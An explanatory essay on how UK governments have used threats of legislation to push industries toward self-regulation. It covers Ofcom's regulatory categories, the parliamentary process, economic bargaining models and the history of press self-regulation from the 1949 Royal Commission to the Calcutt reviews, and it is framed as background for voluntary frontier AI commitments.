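# UK self-regulation under threat of legislation: its record since 1949 and what it suggests for frontier AI

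## What is a legislative threat, and how does the UK carry one out?

Under self-regulation, an industry writes and enforces its own rules, with no legal power behind them. British governments have relied on it for newspapers, advertising, parts of the internet and many other trades, and have often warned that Parliament will make a law if the industry's rules fail. Such a warning, whether from ministers or from Parliament itself, is a legislative threat. Accounts of these threats in Britain usually begin with the press, for which a Royal Commission recommended a voluntary governing council in 1949. The record is newly relevant because frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made largely voluntary safety commitments in the UK.

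A minister can threaten legislation in one sentence of a speech. Turning that threat into a duty that a court or regulator will enforce takes a series of decisions by different people, any of which can stop it.

### Self-regulation, co-regulation and statutory regulation

*Identifying appropriate regulatory solutions* (2008), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, bases its definitions on who can step in when the rules fail, which can be observed. It defines self-regulation as a scheme that an industry runs collectively, without formal oversight from government or a regulator. There is no legal power to enforce the scheme's own rules, though the general law still applies to the firms. Ofcom's example was the Internet Watch Foundation, an industry body that handles reports of child abuse images online. The police enforce the law on the images, but no public body supervised the Foundation.

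Under co-regulation, industry and public authorities jointly run the scheme, in varying proportions. Government or a regulator typically keeps a statutory backstop, meaning a legal power to take over if the industry's arrangement fails. Under statutory regulation, Parliament, ministers or a regulator sets the rules and public authorities enforce them.

Schemes can move between these categories. The body that policed premium-rate phone services began as a self-regulator called ICSTIS. Oftel, the telecoms regulator of the day, then held backstop powers over the field. After the Communications Act 2003 the body became a co-regulator, later renamed PhonepayPlus. Ofcom also found that most self-regulatory schemes existed at least partly because of a perceived threat of legislation. This is decent evidence that threats help to produce schemes, but much weaker evidence that threats produce results,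 because a study of existing schemes would probably miss industries that ignored a warning and set up nothing.

To decide whether an industry can look after a problem itself, Ofcom asks five questions:

1. Do the firms have a collective interest in solving the problem?
2. Would their likely solution serve citizens and consumers?
3. Would individual firms have an incentive to stay out?
4. Would firms that joined be likely to free-ride, taking the credit of membership while cheating on the rules?
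5. Can the industry set clear and straightforward objectives?

Self-regulation suits an industry with a shared interest, clear aims and a solution that fits the public's needs. Where firms have reason to stay out or cheat, Ofcom looks to co-regulation, because a legal power can give them the incentive they lack. Statute is for problems that neither can handle. Ofcom's typical examples are a market with one dominant company, an issue that barely affects firms' sales or reputations, and an industry too large and varied to coordinate. Ofcom's *Initial assessments of when to adopt self- or co-regulation* (2016) summarises the same test.

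In one application of the test, the Radio Centre, which represents commercial radio, proposed that the industry regulate local programming, and Ofcom declined for the time being. In advertising, the industry and consumers share an interest, because misleading advertisements damage the reputation of advertisers and broadcasters. A station owner seeking profit has no such obvious reason to pay for local programmes.

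Consumer groups thought the approach too trusting. The Voice of the Listener and Viewer argued that incentives are specific to a market and a time and may not last, and it wanted Ofcom to keep backstop powers in all but the most exceptional cases. Ofcom accepted the point about incentives and responded with periodic reviews, which are a weak safeguard where nobody has the power to act on the findings. Ofcom was also not a neutral judge, because the Communications Act requires it to have regard to the desirability of promoting effective self-regulation.

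### Four strengths of backstop

How seriously a firm should take a threat depends partly on how much of the law already exists when the minister speaks.

The weakest form of legislative threat is only a minister's warning. David Mellor, then a Home Office minister, gave the best-known British example in 1989, when he said that the popular press was drinking in the last chance saloon.

A reserve power is a stronger threat because Parliament has already passed it in an Act, leaving ministers to decide whether and when to use it. One example was section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013, a rule on newspapers' legal costs that ministers never brought into force.

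A regulator that already holds powers can use them without going back to Parliament. Ofcom has statutory responsibility for television and radio advertising, which it shares with the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) (Ofcom, *Organisations we work with*). Trading standards is the backstop for non-broadcast advertisements, according to a note by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Ofcom renews co-regulatory arrangements with ASA* (2024).

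A code with legal weight is already in force, unlike threatened legislation. The UK Government's *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025), the Cabinet Office manual for officials who prepare bills, describes several legal effects that an Act can give a code. A court may treat a breach as evidence that a firm broke a wider duty, a public authority may have to consider the code in its decisions, or a breach may give a regulator grounds to act. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 gives codes an unusually strong effect, because a breach shifts the burden of proof. The Cabinet Office generally advises against copying this approach.

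Breaching the code is not an offence in itself in any of these cases. Liability always comes from a duty set out elsewhere, so a code is only as strong as the duty or regulator Parliament has tied it to. Some Acts only require a regulator to encourage trade associations to write codes. This adds no legal force to the codes, although a company could truthfully say that they are mentioned in statute.

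### From warning to binding duty

A threat takes longest to carry out when the government has prepared nothing in advance. The relevant Cabinet committee must agree what the law would do before government lawyers can start drafting. Until a bill has a place in the legislative programme, the Cabinet Office allows ministers to say only that they intend to legislate "when parliamentary time allows", and only once colleagues have agreed the policy. The phrase therefore suggests that the policy is settled but no bill has a slot yet.

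The Parliamentary Business and Legislation Committee, which manages the legislative programme for the Cabinet, usually receives about twice as many bids for bills as it has places in a session. Ministers normally announce the chosen bills in the King's Speech, which opens each session of Parliament, and publish a list alongside it. The latest list is the Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), dated 13 May. Ministers can leave out a promised bill without renouncing the promise. The law firm Osborne Clarke noted that the government had promised to let overseas companies move their legal home to the UK "when parliamentary time allows", but that the speech did not mention it.

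A bill that wins a place must pass first reading, second reading, committee, report and third reading in each House. No more than about a third of Commons time tends to be available for government legislation. If the session ends before a bill has passed, the government can carry it into the next one, but it normally does this for only two or three bills a year. A carried-over bill must finish within twelve months of its first reading unless MPs extend the period. A bill is also lost if the Lords insist on an amendment that the Commons have rejected, and the Commons reject it again without offering anything new. The Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949 let the Commons override the Lords in the following session, but the Cabinet Office calls that procedure a rarity and a last resort.

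Royal Assent makes the bill an Act, which comes into force the same day unless it states otherwise, as it often does. Drafters follow the rule in the UK Government's *Handling a bill in Parliament* that an Act should not start within two months of Assent without good reason. Many provisions also need secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an Act. Departments are often short of staff for this, and the Cabinet Office complains that they break up bill teams soon after Assent, with much of the work still to do.

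The next step is commencement, which brings a section into force, and a threat can stall there permanently. The Hansard Society's *Legislation Watch* (2026) cites a House of Lords Library estimate that 480 Acts passed between 1960 and 2020 contain at least one provision that has never come fully into force. One such provision is section 15 of the Care Act 2014, the framework for a lifetime cap on what people pay for social care. Successive governments delayed, redesigned and abandoned the cap, but the section stayed in the Act. In a November 2013 debate, a peer gave a narrower count of 147 Acts since 1997 with sections or schedules that ministers had not commenced (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 7th November 2013*, 2013).

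These totals show how often sections passed by Parliament go unused, but not how often ministers dropped a threat, since a government may simply need time to find money or set up a new body before using a section. The Cabinet Office has told Parliament, in an answer also on Parallel Parliament, that it keeps no central database of such sections. When a member of the Lords asked for the number in April 2026, the minister gave none and replied that each department must keep its own sections under review (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026).

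The courts can do little when ministers leave a provision uncommenced. In 1988 Parliament passed an Act that included a compensation scheme for victims of crime. Ministers did not bring those sections into force and instead introduced a cheaper scheme with no statutory basis. The Fire Brigades Union sued, and in 1995 the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that ministers may not lawfully decide never to commence a provision and must keep the question under review. But judges cannot commence it themselves or order ministers to do so. Monckton Chambers' *British Medical Association and another v Secretary of State for Defence* (2023) explains that the High Court still applied these principles in 2022, in a case about a section of the Employment Rights Act 1996 that was not yet in force. A minister who keeps deferring commencement, even for 25 years, is therefore on safer legal ground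 than one who rules it out.

The last requirement is a regulator ready to act. In December 2025 the government added cyberflashing and encouraging serious self-harm to the priority offences under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom, which was already running the regime, published its revised documents and guidance the following June in *New priority offences* (2026). Changes to the codes under the Act also go to Parliament in draft, with papers such as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Explanatory Memorandum to Draft Amendments to the Illegal Content Codes of Practice* (2025). A new regulator would presumably need much longer.

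Elections and changes of minister can interrupt this process at any stage. No ordinary government bill has ever carried over from one Parliament to the next, so an election ends any bill still in progress, and the next government must decide whether to start again. A minister's warning is less secure still, because it does not bind a successor. Even a signed commencement order may not take effect as planned. In June 2026 the prisons minister, Lord Timpson, signed an order to bring earlier release for many prisoners into force on 2 September. By the end of July a new Prime Minister had said the government would pause it.

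### Four outcomes, and two things to measure

Each threat in the British record can go into one of four groups:

- Compliance without a law: the industry changes the conduct in question, and no binding duty comes into force.
- A law that was triggered: the industry falls short, the trigger arrives (the event, date or finding that should turn the threat into law), and a binding duty comes into force.
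- A lapse: the threat ends without a law and without the conduct it demanded.
- A threat renewed without result: ministers repeat the warning, perhaps with a fresh deadline, while conduct stays as it was and no law comes.

An Act counts as a triggered law only once its key section is in force. Until then it is still a threat, in the stronger form of a reserve power. A law can also be introduced for reasons unrelated to the threat. In 2008 ministers were planning new backstop powers over video on demand because a 2007 European directive required regulation, regardless of what the companies had done. Nobody announces that a threat has lapsed, so a sensible test is whether ministers have withdrawn the warning or repealed the power, or whether a new government has taken office and left the matter alone.

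Judging whether firms complied requires knowing what they did, but the most readily available evidence is usually a list of signatories. Ofcom's questions treat staying out of a scheme and free-riding within it as separate risks. The distinction matters because a company may join to look good and then cheat to save money. *How to Succeed in the Senior Civil Service*, a guide for officials, gives the example of the Lending Standards Board, which oversees voluntary standards in banking and has no formal powers. One unnamed bank reimbursed only 2% of fraud victims. A single bank is little evidence about the others, but a count of signatories would not have revealed its low reimbursement rate.

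The same gap can occur under a statute. Large companies have a legal duty to report how quickly they pay their suppliers, but according to the same guide many disregard it because nobody effectively enforces it. Conversely, companies that do not sign up may still have their own arrangements, as some video-on-demand companies did when they stayed outside their industry's association in 2008.

So each case needs a measure of participation and a measure of conduct. Ofcom judges participation by whether members make up a very high proportion of the traders in a market or serve the vast majority of its consumers. For conduct, it recommends published performance indicators, audits of members, and disclosure of the penalties imposed. In August 2008 Ofcom reviewed the mobile phone operators' 2004 code on young people's access to adult content, and found that it covered all the relevant suppliers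 and was effective in restricting access.

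## Why would a threat of legislation change what companies do?

When a company spends money to change its conduct after a minister's warning, though no law requires it to, this is usually explained as an attempt to lower the chance of a law it would like even less. *Legislative Threats* (Halfteck, 2006) uses ten case studies to describe an informal political bargain, in which legislators demand a change in conduct and promise, usually without saying so, to leave the subject alone if they get it. There is no written contract, and courts do not enforce the deal.

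The promise not to legislate if companies change matters as much as the threat itself. A company that expects the law whatever it does, as British video-on-demand companies could in 2008, has little reason to change early.

Halfteck sees advantages in the bargain. Companies know their own costs and technology better than legislators do, and negotiating under a threat reveals some of that knowledge. Firms can also adjust their own rules faster than Parliament can amend an Act. But Halfteck opposes the practice because a legislator who gets results by threat avoids both a vote and judicial review of the resulting rules. Halfteck proposes instead an Act aimed at outcomes, with delayed effect, conditions and an expiry date. The constitutional objections about the President's veto and the rights of American states have no British equivalent, but those about votes and judicial review apply in Britain.

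### What makes a threat credible?

A threat of legislation changes what companies do only if they believe that the minister would press for a law and that the law would have a fair chance of passing. Even a sincere minister's bill has little chance of passing if it never gets a place in the legislative programme.

Halfteck lists three things that make a threat to legislate credible: commitments made in advance, a reputation for following through, and emotion. A minister who has given the Commons a date will be embarrassed if no bill appears by then. A government that has recently legislated against one industry will find it easier to convince the next that it is serious. Anger can also make a threat credible, because an angry legislator may act when a calculating one would not.

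*Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) studies the simpler case of one person using a threat to demand money from another. If carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off and nothing binds them to do it, the threat fails because the victim can expect them to back down. If carrying it out would benefit the threatener, success depends on whether they could take the payment and then repeat the threat.

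Legislation uses scarce parliamentary time, so a government with only a mild interest in an industry has good reason to back down from a threat to legislate. Companies are more likely to believe a government that is eager to legislate, but they may doubt that any concession would satisfy it. The most effective threat therefore probably comes from a government that would legislate if companies did nothing but would prefer not to if they changed.

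### How much can a threat buy?

*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) gave economists their standard model of agreements in which a polluter promises a certain cut in emissions and the regulator holds off from legislation. Their 1997 working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, contains the main results. With a single firm, there is always some agreement that suits both sides. The firm generally cleans up more when a law is more likely to follow failed talks. If a law is likely enough, the agreement can reach the level of clean-up that is best for society, but this is not guaranteed.

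A much simpler version, meant only as an illustration, shows the quantities involved. Suppose a firm can choose any level of voluntary effort v, at a cost of v². A law would require effort s at a cost of (1 + k)s², where k is the proportional extra cost of doing the same thing under statute, because of paperwork and rigid methods, for example. If the firm refuses to cooperate, a law passes with probability p. If no law passes, the firm does nothing and pays nothing.

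Refusing therefore costs the firm p(1 + k)s² on average, while agreeing costs v². The firm is willing to agree as long as

v² ≤ p(1 + k)s², or equivalently v ≤ s√(p(1 + k)).

| Chance of a law (p) | Extra cost of statute (k) | Most the firm would offer | Average effort if talks fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.2s | 0.04s |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.5s | 0.25s |
| 1 | 0 | s | s |
| 1 | 0.44 | 1.2s | s |

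If a statute adds no extra cost, the firm will offer up to half of the legal standard when the chance of a law is one in four, and up to a fifth when it is one in 25. These offers are larger than the odds suggest because cost is assumed to rise with the square of effort, so half the effort costs a quarter as much. The result depends heavily on that assumption. If cost rose in proportion to effort, a one-in-four threat would lead the firm to offer at most a quarter of the standard.

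The last column shows the government's average result if it refuses a deal. At p = 0.25 it gets the full standard a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, which averages 0.25s. A government that cares only about the average should accept anything better than that, so a deal is possible anywhere between a quarter and a half of the legal standard. Where it falls in that range depends on who bargains harder.

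In the bottom row, the law is certain to pass, and complying with it would cost the firm 44% more than making the same effort voluntarily. Since √1.44 = 1.2, the firm would go 20% beyond the legal standard to avoid the statute. This is the most favourable case for threats, and it requires a law that is both likely and costly. At the same extra cost (k = 0.44), the chance of a law must be about 69% before the firm will offer even to match the standard.

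### Why firms may do just enough

The figures in the table are the most a firm would offer, and it will offer less if that is enough to prevent legislation. A government legislates only if the gain over current conduct outweighs what it loses politically, including the other bills it has to give up. Suppose that loss equals the benefit of 30% of the legal standard. Once firms have reached 70% of the standard, the remaining gain does not justify a bill and the threat disappears. With k = 0, firms would go that far, but no further, to avoid any threat with at least a 49% chance of becoming law.

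*Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) models a campaign group, instead of the government, as bearing the political cost. The group campaigns for a law only if the chance of success, multiplied by the improvement the law would bring, exceeds the cost of the campaign. The industry can therefore prevent the campaign by making just enough of that improvement beforehand.

In their formulas, a higher chance of legislation can lead to less voluntary effort. Suppose, for illustration, that a law would require effort of 0.5 and a campaign for it costs 0.02. If the campaign has a 5% chance of success, the industry can prevent it with effort of 0.1, which costs less than running the risk. At 50%, prevention takes effort of 0.46, which costs more than the risk, so the industry does better to do nothing and take its chances with the legislature. At 95%, prevention takes about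 0.48, which again costs less than the risk.

Segerson and Miceli generally found the opposite, because their model treats partial efforts differently. In their model, the regulator negotiates with the industry and can drop the law in return for a modest effort. In Lyon and Maxwell's, the industry acts alone, and any effort too small to stop the campaign is wasted. A minister in talks with a trade association is closer to the first case, so Lyon and Maxwell's result is probably less relevant to explicit British threats than to companies trying to keep an issue off the agenda.

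Lyon and Maxwell also found that companies may do more when they are unsure how determined their opponents are, because they guard against the most determined ones. They offer this as an explanation for why some American companies were cutting greenhouse gas emissions while the federal government opposed mandatory limits.

A company can also reduce the chance of a law directly. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant 2003) treats that chance as the result of a lobbying contest between environmental groups and polluters. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant 2010) describes a subtler method, in which a firm makes a modest improvement before talks begin. The regulator then has less to gain from a law, puts less work into getting one, and so negotiates with a weaker threat. In the model, this leaves society worse off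 than if the firm had waited. If the regulator's only option is to legislate, the same early improvement makes society better off. If the regulator can influence how strict the law is but not whether it passes, the improvement makes no difference to welfare.

Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019), in *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, reach a similar conclusion about financial reporting. In their model, two firms compete for an investor's money, and each decides how accurate its public reports will be before it knows its own results. A regulator then decides whether to impose a minimum standard, which it can do only at a cost. Without the threat of regulation, the firms may disclose little or nothing. Under the threat, firms offering risky investments disclose just enough to make regulation not worth its cost, so the cheaper regulation is, the more they have to disclose. With safer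 investments, however, one firm may disclose everything while the other discloses less, and investors can then do better than they would under regulation.

Firms can misjudge how much self-regulation is enough to avoid legislation, or fail to agree on it. In 2007 Harvey Pitt, a former head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, told accountants that either hedge funds would regulate themselves or the government would. Suijs and Wielhouwer note that the funds failed to prevent regulation by disclosing more, and that laws followed in both the United States and Europe.

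Lyon and Maxwell assume that a company cannot undo its voluntary effort. That is reasonable for a filter on a factory chimney, but much less so for complaints staff, whom a company can let go once the minister's attention has moved on. Where effort is easy to reverse, conduct can be expected to worsen again after a threat fades, even if the original response was genuine.

### Free riding

Ministers usually threaten a whole industry, but each firm decides for itself whether to comply. Suppose an industry has ten firms, complying costs each firm 1, a law would cost each firm 3, and the minister will legislate if fewer than eight comply.

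If exactly eight firms comply, the arrangement is stable. If one of the eight stopped, it would bring on the law and pay 3 instead of 1. The other two firms avoid the law without paying anything, so they have no reason to join. If a ninth firm did comply, it could stop without bringing on the law.

It is also stable for no firm to comply. A firm that complied alone would pay 1 and still face the law, so no firm wants to go first. All ten firms are better off when eight comply than when none does, but each firm's choice depends on what it expects the others to do. A trade association can help a lot just by telling each firm that enough others have agreed.

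The minister could end the free riding by demanding that all ten firms comply, but then any one firm could trigger the law by doing nothing. A firm might do so if it expected the law to hurt its rivals more than itself.

Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, give an example with two identical firms, each emitting 10 units of pollution and earning $100. The regulator wants total emissions of 16 units and will impose a tax of $4 a unit if the firms miss the target, which would leave each firm with $64. If both cut to 8 units, each earns $96. If only one takes part, it has to cut to 6 units and earns $84, while the other still earns $100. The stable result is that one firm makes all the cuts, because it earns more that way than it would under the tax.

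The target is met, and both firms are better off than under the tax. But the cuts cost more in total, because one firm makes expensive cuts while the other skips cheap ones. With a stricter target of 12 units, both firms refusing also becomes a stable outcome.

In the general version of Dawson and Segerson's model, with many firms, some firms still take part, others free-ride and the industry meets its target. But Segerson and Miceli found that free riding can make an agreement less likely. Dawson and Segerson's result relies on a known target and a certain penalty. A minister who tells an industry only that it must do better provides neither, so firms cannot tell whether their own contribution would make the difference. Dawson and Segerson also cite a 1997 European Environment Agency survey, which found a high degree of free riding among small and medium-sized firms in agreements made through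 trade associations. According to the survey, these free riders could bring down the whole agreement even if they added little to the pollution.

Low participation therefore does not prove that a scheme has failed. Suijs and Wielhouwer conclude that the authorities sometimes need only a few firms to take part, preferably the market leaders. Partial participation works for harms that add up across an industry, such as pollution, but works badly where a single firm outside the scheme can cause serious harm.

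Firms can sometimes overcome the problem among themselves. Nentjes and de Vries (2011), in *On Coordination of Abatement in Voluntary Agreements*, model an agreement in which each firm offers to cut its pollution by an amount that depends on how much the others will cut theirs. Firms offer more than they would separately, and those with low costs, or with most to lose from regulation, take on the largest share. Nentjes and de Vries add that no agreement is possible unless the threat of regulation is credible.

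### Evidence from the United States

The theory is hard to test because threats of legislation are hard to observe. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat, reasoning that citizens who are already organised can campaign for regulation more easily. They compared American states using the toxic chemical releases that industrial plants have to report. Between 1988 and 1992, releases fell faster in states with more conservation group members, and also in states where releases had been high at the start.

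This is what the theory predicts, but other explanations are possible. A state with many conservationists also has customers who avoid polluting companies and employees who would rather not work for them. The study measures the general likelihood of political action, so it cannot isolate the effect of any particular warning by a legislator. Historians of American finance similarly disagree about companies that published accounts before the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required it. Some have taken this as evidence that markets were working, others as an attempt to avoid stricter rules.

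In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, and tested whether those that had committed to police themselves then improved their compliance. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and less likely to if they had a history of poor compliance.

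Short and Toffel also found that facilities were more likely to keep a commitment if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions, which is hard to reconcile with the bargaining theory. In the simple model, everyone can see what a firm does, so a threat that makes it sign an agreement also makes it comply. A real company may find it easier to sign, wait for the pressure to drop and change very little. Short and Toffel suggest that the way regulators enforce the law can strengthen or undermine a company's own sense that it ought to comply.

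The finding may also partly reflect who volunteers, since facilities that come forward without being threatened were perhaps more willing from the start than those that sign up under threat. On either explanation, a signature given under threat is weaker evidence of future conduct than one given freely. Ministers may still have reason to make threats, because the reluctant companies might otherwise have promised nothing.

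The threat in Short and Toffel's study was also of penalties under an existing law, with inspectors to enforce it. An industry facing only a threat of legislation may have no inspectors. If close surveillance makes companies keep their promises, then companies that are threatened with legislation but not independently checked should keep theirs less reliably than the facilities in the study did.

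### What the theory predicts

The British cases can test these predictions, which "Which conditions made threats work?" compares with the record:

1. Threats that companies believe should change conduct more than threats they doubt. A bill in preparation, an unused reserve power or a recent law against another industry should all help.
2. Compliance should settle near the lowest level that makes ministers lose interest, and usually below what the law would have required. Firms should exceed the legal standard only if the law is both likely and much more expensive than voluntary action.
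3. Where changes are easy to reverse, conduct should get worse again after the threat fades.
4. Industries with a few large firms or a strong trade association should respond better than scattered ones, and a clear target should work better than a general demand to improve.
5. Without independent checks, the number of signatories should rise more than conduct improves. The companies with the worst records should be the least likely to keep their word.
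6. Companies should do little if they expect a law regardless of their conduct, or expect ministers to come back with further demands.

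## Did threats of a press law improve press self-regulation, 1949 to 2011?

Newspapers reformed or replaced their own regulator several times between 1949 and 2011, usually after an official inquiry criticised it and sometimes after a threat of legislation. They almost always did less than the inquiry asked, and no government created a statutory press regulator. The fullest official account is the 2012 report of the Leveson Inquiry, a judge-led inquiry into the press that began in 2011. It describes a recurring cycle of scandal, inquiry, partial reform and relapse.

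Harker, Street and Cross (2016) examined the Cabinet papers in *Moving in concentric circles* and found that account too simple. Until the late 1980s, newspaper closures and the concentration of ownership prompted most of the inquiries. Ministers often had no wish to legislate, so some of the early threats were weak from the start.

### Four rounds, 1949 to 1977

The Leveson Inquiry's history and the inquiries' own recommendations give these terms for the first four rounds:

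| Report | What it asked for | What the press conceded | What the press left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Royal Commission, 1949 | A General Council of the Press with a fifth of its members from outside the industry, a code of conduct and power to rule on anyone's complaint | A General Council, in 1953 | Outside members, an outside chairman, and complaints from third parties except at the Council's discretion |
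| Second Royal Commission, 1962 | The outside members and powers proposed in 1949 | A renamed Press Council in 1963, with an outside chairman and a fifth of its members from outside | Any rule on how prominently papers must print rulings against them |
| Younger Committee on Privacy, 1972 | Half the members from outside, rulings printed as prominently as the original story, and a written digest of privacy rulings | Four more outside members, making ten against twenty from the industry | Equal numbers, the prominence rule and the digest |
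| Third Royal Commission, 1977 | Equal numbers, a written code, front-page rulings where necessary, and a conciliator | More outside members, a conciliator and open nominations | The code and the front-page rule |

The first Royal Commission had no threat of legislation behind it. Herbert Morrison, the deputy prime minister, told the Cabinet in 1946 that he did not expect the inquiry to lead to legislation, because publicity alone would stop bad practices. The Commission firmly opposed state regulation. Publishers then argued for more than three years over what the press council should look like.

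In November 1952 C. J. Simmons, a Labour backbencher, introduced a private member's bill (one brought by an individual MP rather than the government) to create a press council by statute. Publishers quickly agreed on a voluntary council that the Conservative government would accept, and the bill went no further. Simmons warned that he or others would bring a similar bill if the council failed.

The second Royal Commission, under Lord Shawcross, made a more precise threat. It recommended that the government set a deadline, which the Leveson Inquiry gives as two years, and then legislate for a council with power to levy the industry. The press responded within about a year by appointing a retired law lord, Lord Devlin, to chair a council that had the share of outside members proposed in 1949.

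This is the clearest early case of a threat getting a result, but the result had little to do with reporters' behaviour. According to Harker and colleagues, Shawcross complained that the old council had spent nearly all its time on professional standards and neglected research into the industry. Shawcross also said that the second inquiry might have been unnecessary if the press had carried out the 1949 proposals. The Leveson Inquiry quotes this as a comment on the failure to learn from the first Commission, but in context it was about the missing research. Papers were soon accused of paying for stories about the Profumo scandal and paying witnesses in the Moors murders case.

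The Younger Committee shows how an inquiry can take pressure off an industry. In January 1970 the Cabinet faced a private member's bill from the Labour MP Brian Walden that would have created a general right to privacy. Ministers agreed to give the Home Secretary whatever support he needed to defeat it, and offered its supporters a committee instead. The committee did not threaten to put the Press Council on a statutory footing. Its survey also found no clear evidence that the public saw the press as the main threat to privacy, which gave ministers little reason to demand more than the industry offered.

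The third Royal Commission, under the academic Oliver McGregor, suggested that a statute might be needed if reform failed. But it set no deadline, and ministers were preoccupied with the economy and the survival of newspapers. The Press Council rejected five of the Commission's twelve proposals for reform outright.

The press moved fastest when it faced a bill in 1952 and a proposed deadline in 1962. Four cases are too few to prove much, and the press mostly conceded changes to the council's membership and procedures. Nobody seems to have counted intrusive stories before and after each reform, so these cases provide very little evidence about whether newspapers behaved better.

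### "Positively the last chance"

By the 1980s newspapers were openly ridiculing the Press Council's rulings, and the National Union of Journalists had left because it considered the Council incapable of reform. The Sun's libel of Elton John and its coverage of the Hillsborough football disaster added to public anger. In the 1988–89 session two private members' bills, one on privacy and one on a right of reply, passed committee stage in the Commons with cross-party support. The government responded in April 1989 by asking the barrister David Calcutt to chair a committee on privacy and the press.

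In June 1990, Calcutt's committee recommended replacing the Press Council with a new voluntary body, the Press Complaints Commission, and set out a statutory system to use if the Commission failed. The Home Secretary, David Waddington, accepted the plan the same day, according to Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament. He gave the industry 12 months to set up the Commission and promised to review it after 18 months of operation. He called this "positively the last chance" for an effective voluntary system.

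The threat had two further steps. If individual papers defied the Commission, Parliament would make it a statutory body. If the press never set it up, or the whole system broke down, a tribunal of a judge and two assessors would take over, with power to award compensation and stop publication by injunction. No earlier threat to the press had included a deadline, a review date and a worked-out alternative.

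The threat had a gap, which the press found. Calcutt (1993) recalled in *Review of Press Self-Regulation* that the committee had wanted a statutory system if the press failed to implement all its recommendations on the Commission within 12 months. Waddington promised to legislate only if "no steps are taken" to set up the Commission or if the system later failed. The press could therefore leave out important parts of the Commission and still meet Waddington's condition, though not the committee's.

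That is roughly what happened. Five publishers' associations created a body to fund the Commission, which opened on 1 January 1991, less than seven months after Waddington's statement. It had a written code, which the press had refused in 1977, but a committee of editors wrote it. Calcutt's committee had asked for an independent body to appoint the Commission's members, but the Leveson Inquiry found that the first chairman, the same McGregor, chose them himself. The Commission also did not commit to taking complaints from third parties and had no investigators of its own.

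David Mellor said the press was "drinking in the last chance saloon" at the beginning of this round. The Leveson Inquiry report dates the remark to July 1992 in one paragraph and to December 1989 in the next. July 1992 cannot be right, because Mellor was National Heritage Secretary by then, and both Calcutt and Harker and colleagues describe him as a Home Office minister when he made the remark. Harker and colleagues say he made it on the Channel 4 programme *Hard News*.

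Calcutt's wording implies that Mellor made the remark after the June 1990 report, but Harker and colleagues treat it as part of the background to that report. Learning on Screen's catalogue entry *David Mellor on broadcasting bill* (1989) confirms that he was at the Home Office on 14 December 1989, so December 1989 is the best-supported date. The confusion may come from the 18-month trial. In the Leveson Inquiry's *Afternoon Hearing on 26 June 2012* (2012), Mellor said he had ordered a second review in July 1992 because the trial period had ended. In its report, the Inquiry instead counts the 18 months from his saloon remark, which does not fit either date.

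### The 1993 verdict and the case for the Commission

Calcutt carried out that second review alone and published it in January 1993. He found that the Commission was not an effective regulator, because the industry had set it up, paid for it, dominated it and written its code. He recommended a statutory tribunal that could fine newspapers, award compensation and prevent publication.

Calcutt was concerned that the Commission was not independent, and he believed that the press had already gone as far as it was willing to go. He also criticised the Commission's handling of several cases, including the *Sunday Times* serialisation of Andrew Morton's book on the Princess of Wales and the stories about Mellor's private life. He did not find that the system had seriously broken down or that any single paper had behaved as a maverick, either of which would have met one of the committee's conditions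 for legislation.

The Commission's defenders had a reasonable case, part of which Calcutt accepted. The Commission handled complaints promptly, and newspapers generally published its rulings without mocking them, which the Press Council had not achieved. In a Lords debate in July 1992, Lord Stevens, chairman of the company that owned the Express papers, said the Commission had forced the press into useful self-examination. Lord Hemingford, who had opposed Calcutt's scheme, thought the few editors who caused most concern had changed their behaviour. Even Lord Wyatt, who wanted a privacy law, said the Commission had enforced most of its 16-clause code well but had failed on privacy.

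The Commission pointed out that only about 7% of complaints concerned privacy. It argued it could weigh privacy against the public interest more flexibly than a court. Others said two years was too short a trial.

The low number of privacy complaints is weak evidence of good behaviour. Calcutt found that the people concerned had complained in only three of the prominent cases he reviewed, and suggested that some of the others might have feared more publicity.

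The most interesting evidence that threats worked came from News International, Rupert Murdoch's British newspaper company. It said that since early 1990 editors had stopped making exceptions for sensational stories with no public interest justification, partly for fear of triggering a privacy law. This is direct testimony, but the company had an obvious reason to offer it. Its own papers cast doubt on the claim in 1992, when the *Sunday Times* serialised the Morton book and the *Sun* published details of the Princess's private conversations.

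### Why the government declined

Peter Brooke, Mellor's successor, gave the government's first response on 14 January 1993. As Hansard (1993) records, he agreed that the Commission was neither effective nor truly independent, and called Calcutt's analysis of its shortcomings compelling. But he said a statutory body would be a step of some constitutional significance, which the government would be "extremely reluctant" to take. He did promise new criminal offences against physical intrusion and covert surveillance.

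The Opposition did not want the tribunal either. Labour's Ann Clwyd said censors appointed by the government would not improve the press. Her colleague Clive Soley, whose own bill would have created a statutory press authority, said he would not support a privacy bill in the climate of the time. In March the Commons National Heritage Committee also proposed a voluntary commission backed by a statutory ombudsman instead of the tribunal. By the spring of 1993 the press could see that the specific law it had been threatened with had few supporters.

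The threat of a privacy law lasted longer. In July 1993 the Lord Chancellor consulted on a tort of infringement of privacy, which would have let people sue for invasions of private life. According to Harker and colleagues, a government paper with firm proposals on the tort and the new offences was nearly finished early in 1994. In March the Prime Minister, John Major, told ministers to start again.

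The government did not formally respond until July 1995, in *Privacy and Media Intrusion*. It rejected the tribunal because statutory controls might open the way to regulating content and expose ministers to charges of censorship. It also thought it wrong to delegate decisions on remedies in this field to a tribunal.

The difficulty with the intrusion offences was drafting them. Calcutt's wording would have made it a crime to photograph the Queen on the balcony of Buckingham Palace without her consent. Ministers said they could find no defences that protected serious investigations without being so wide that they made the offences meaningless.

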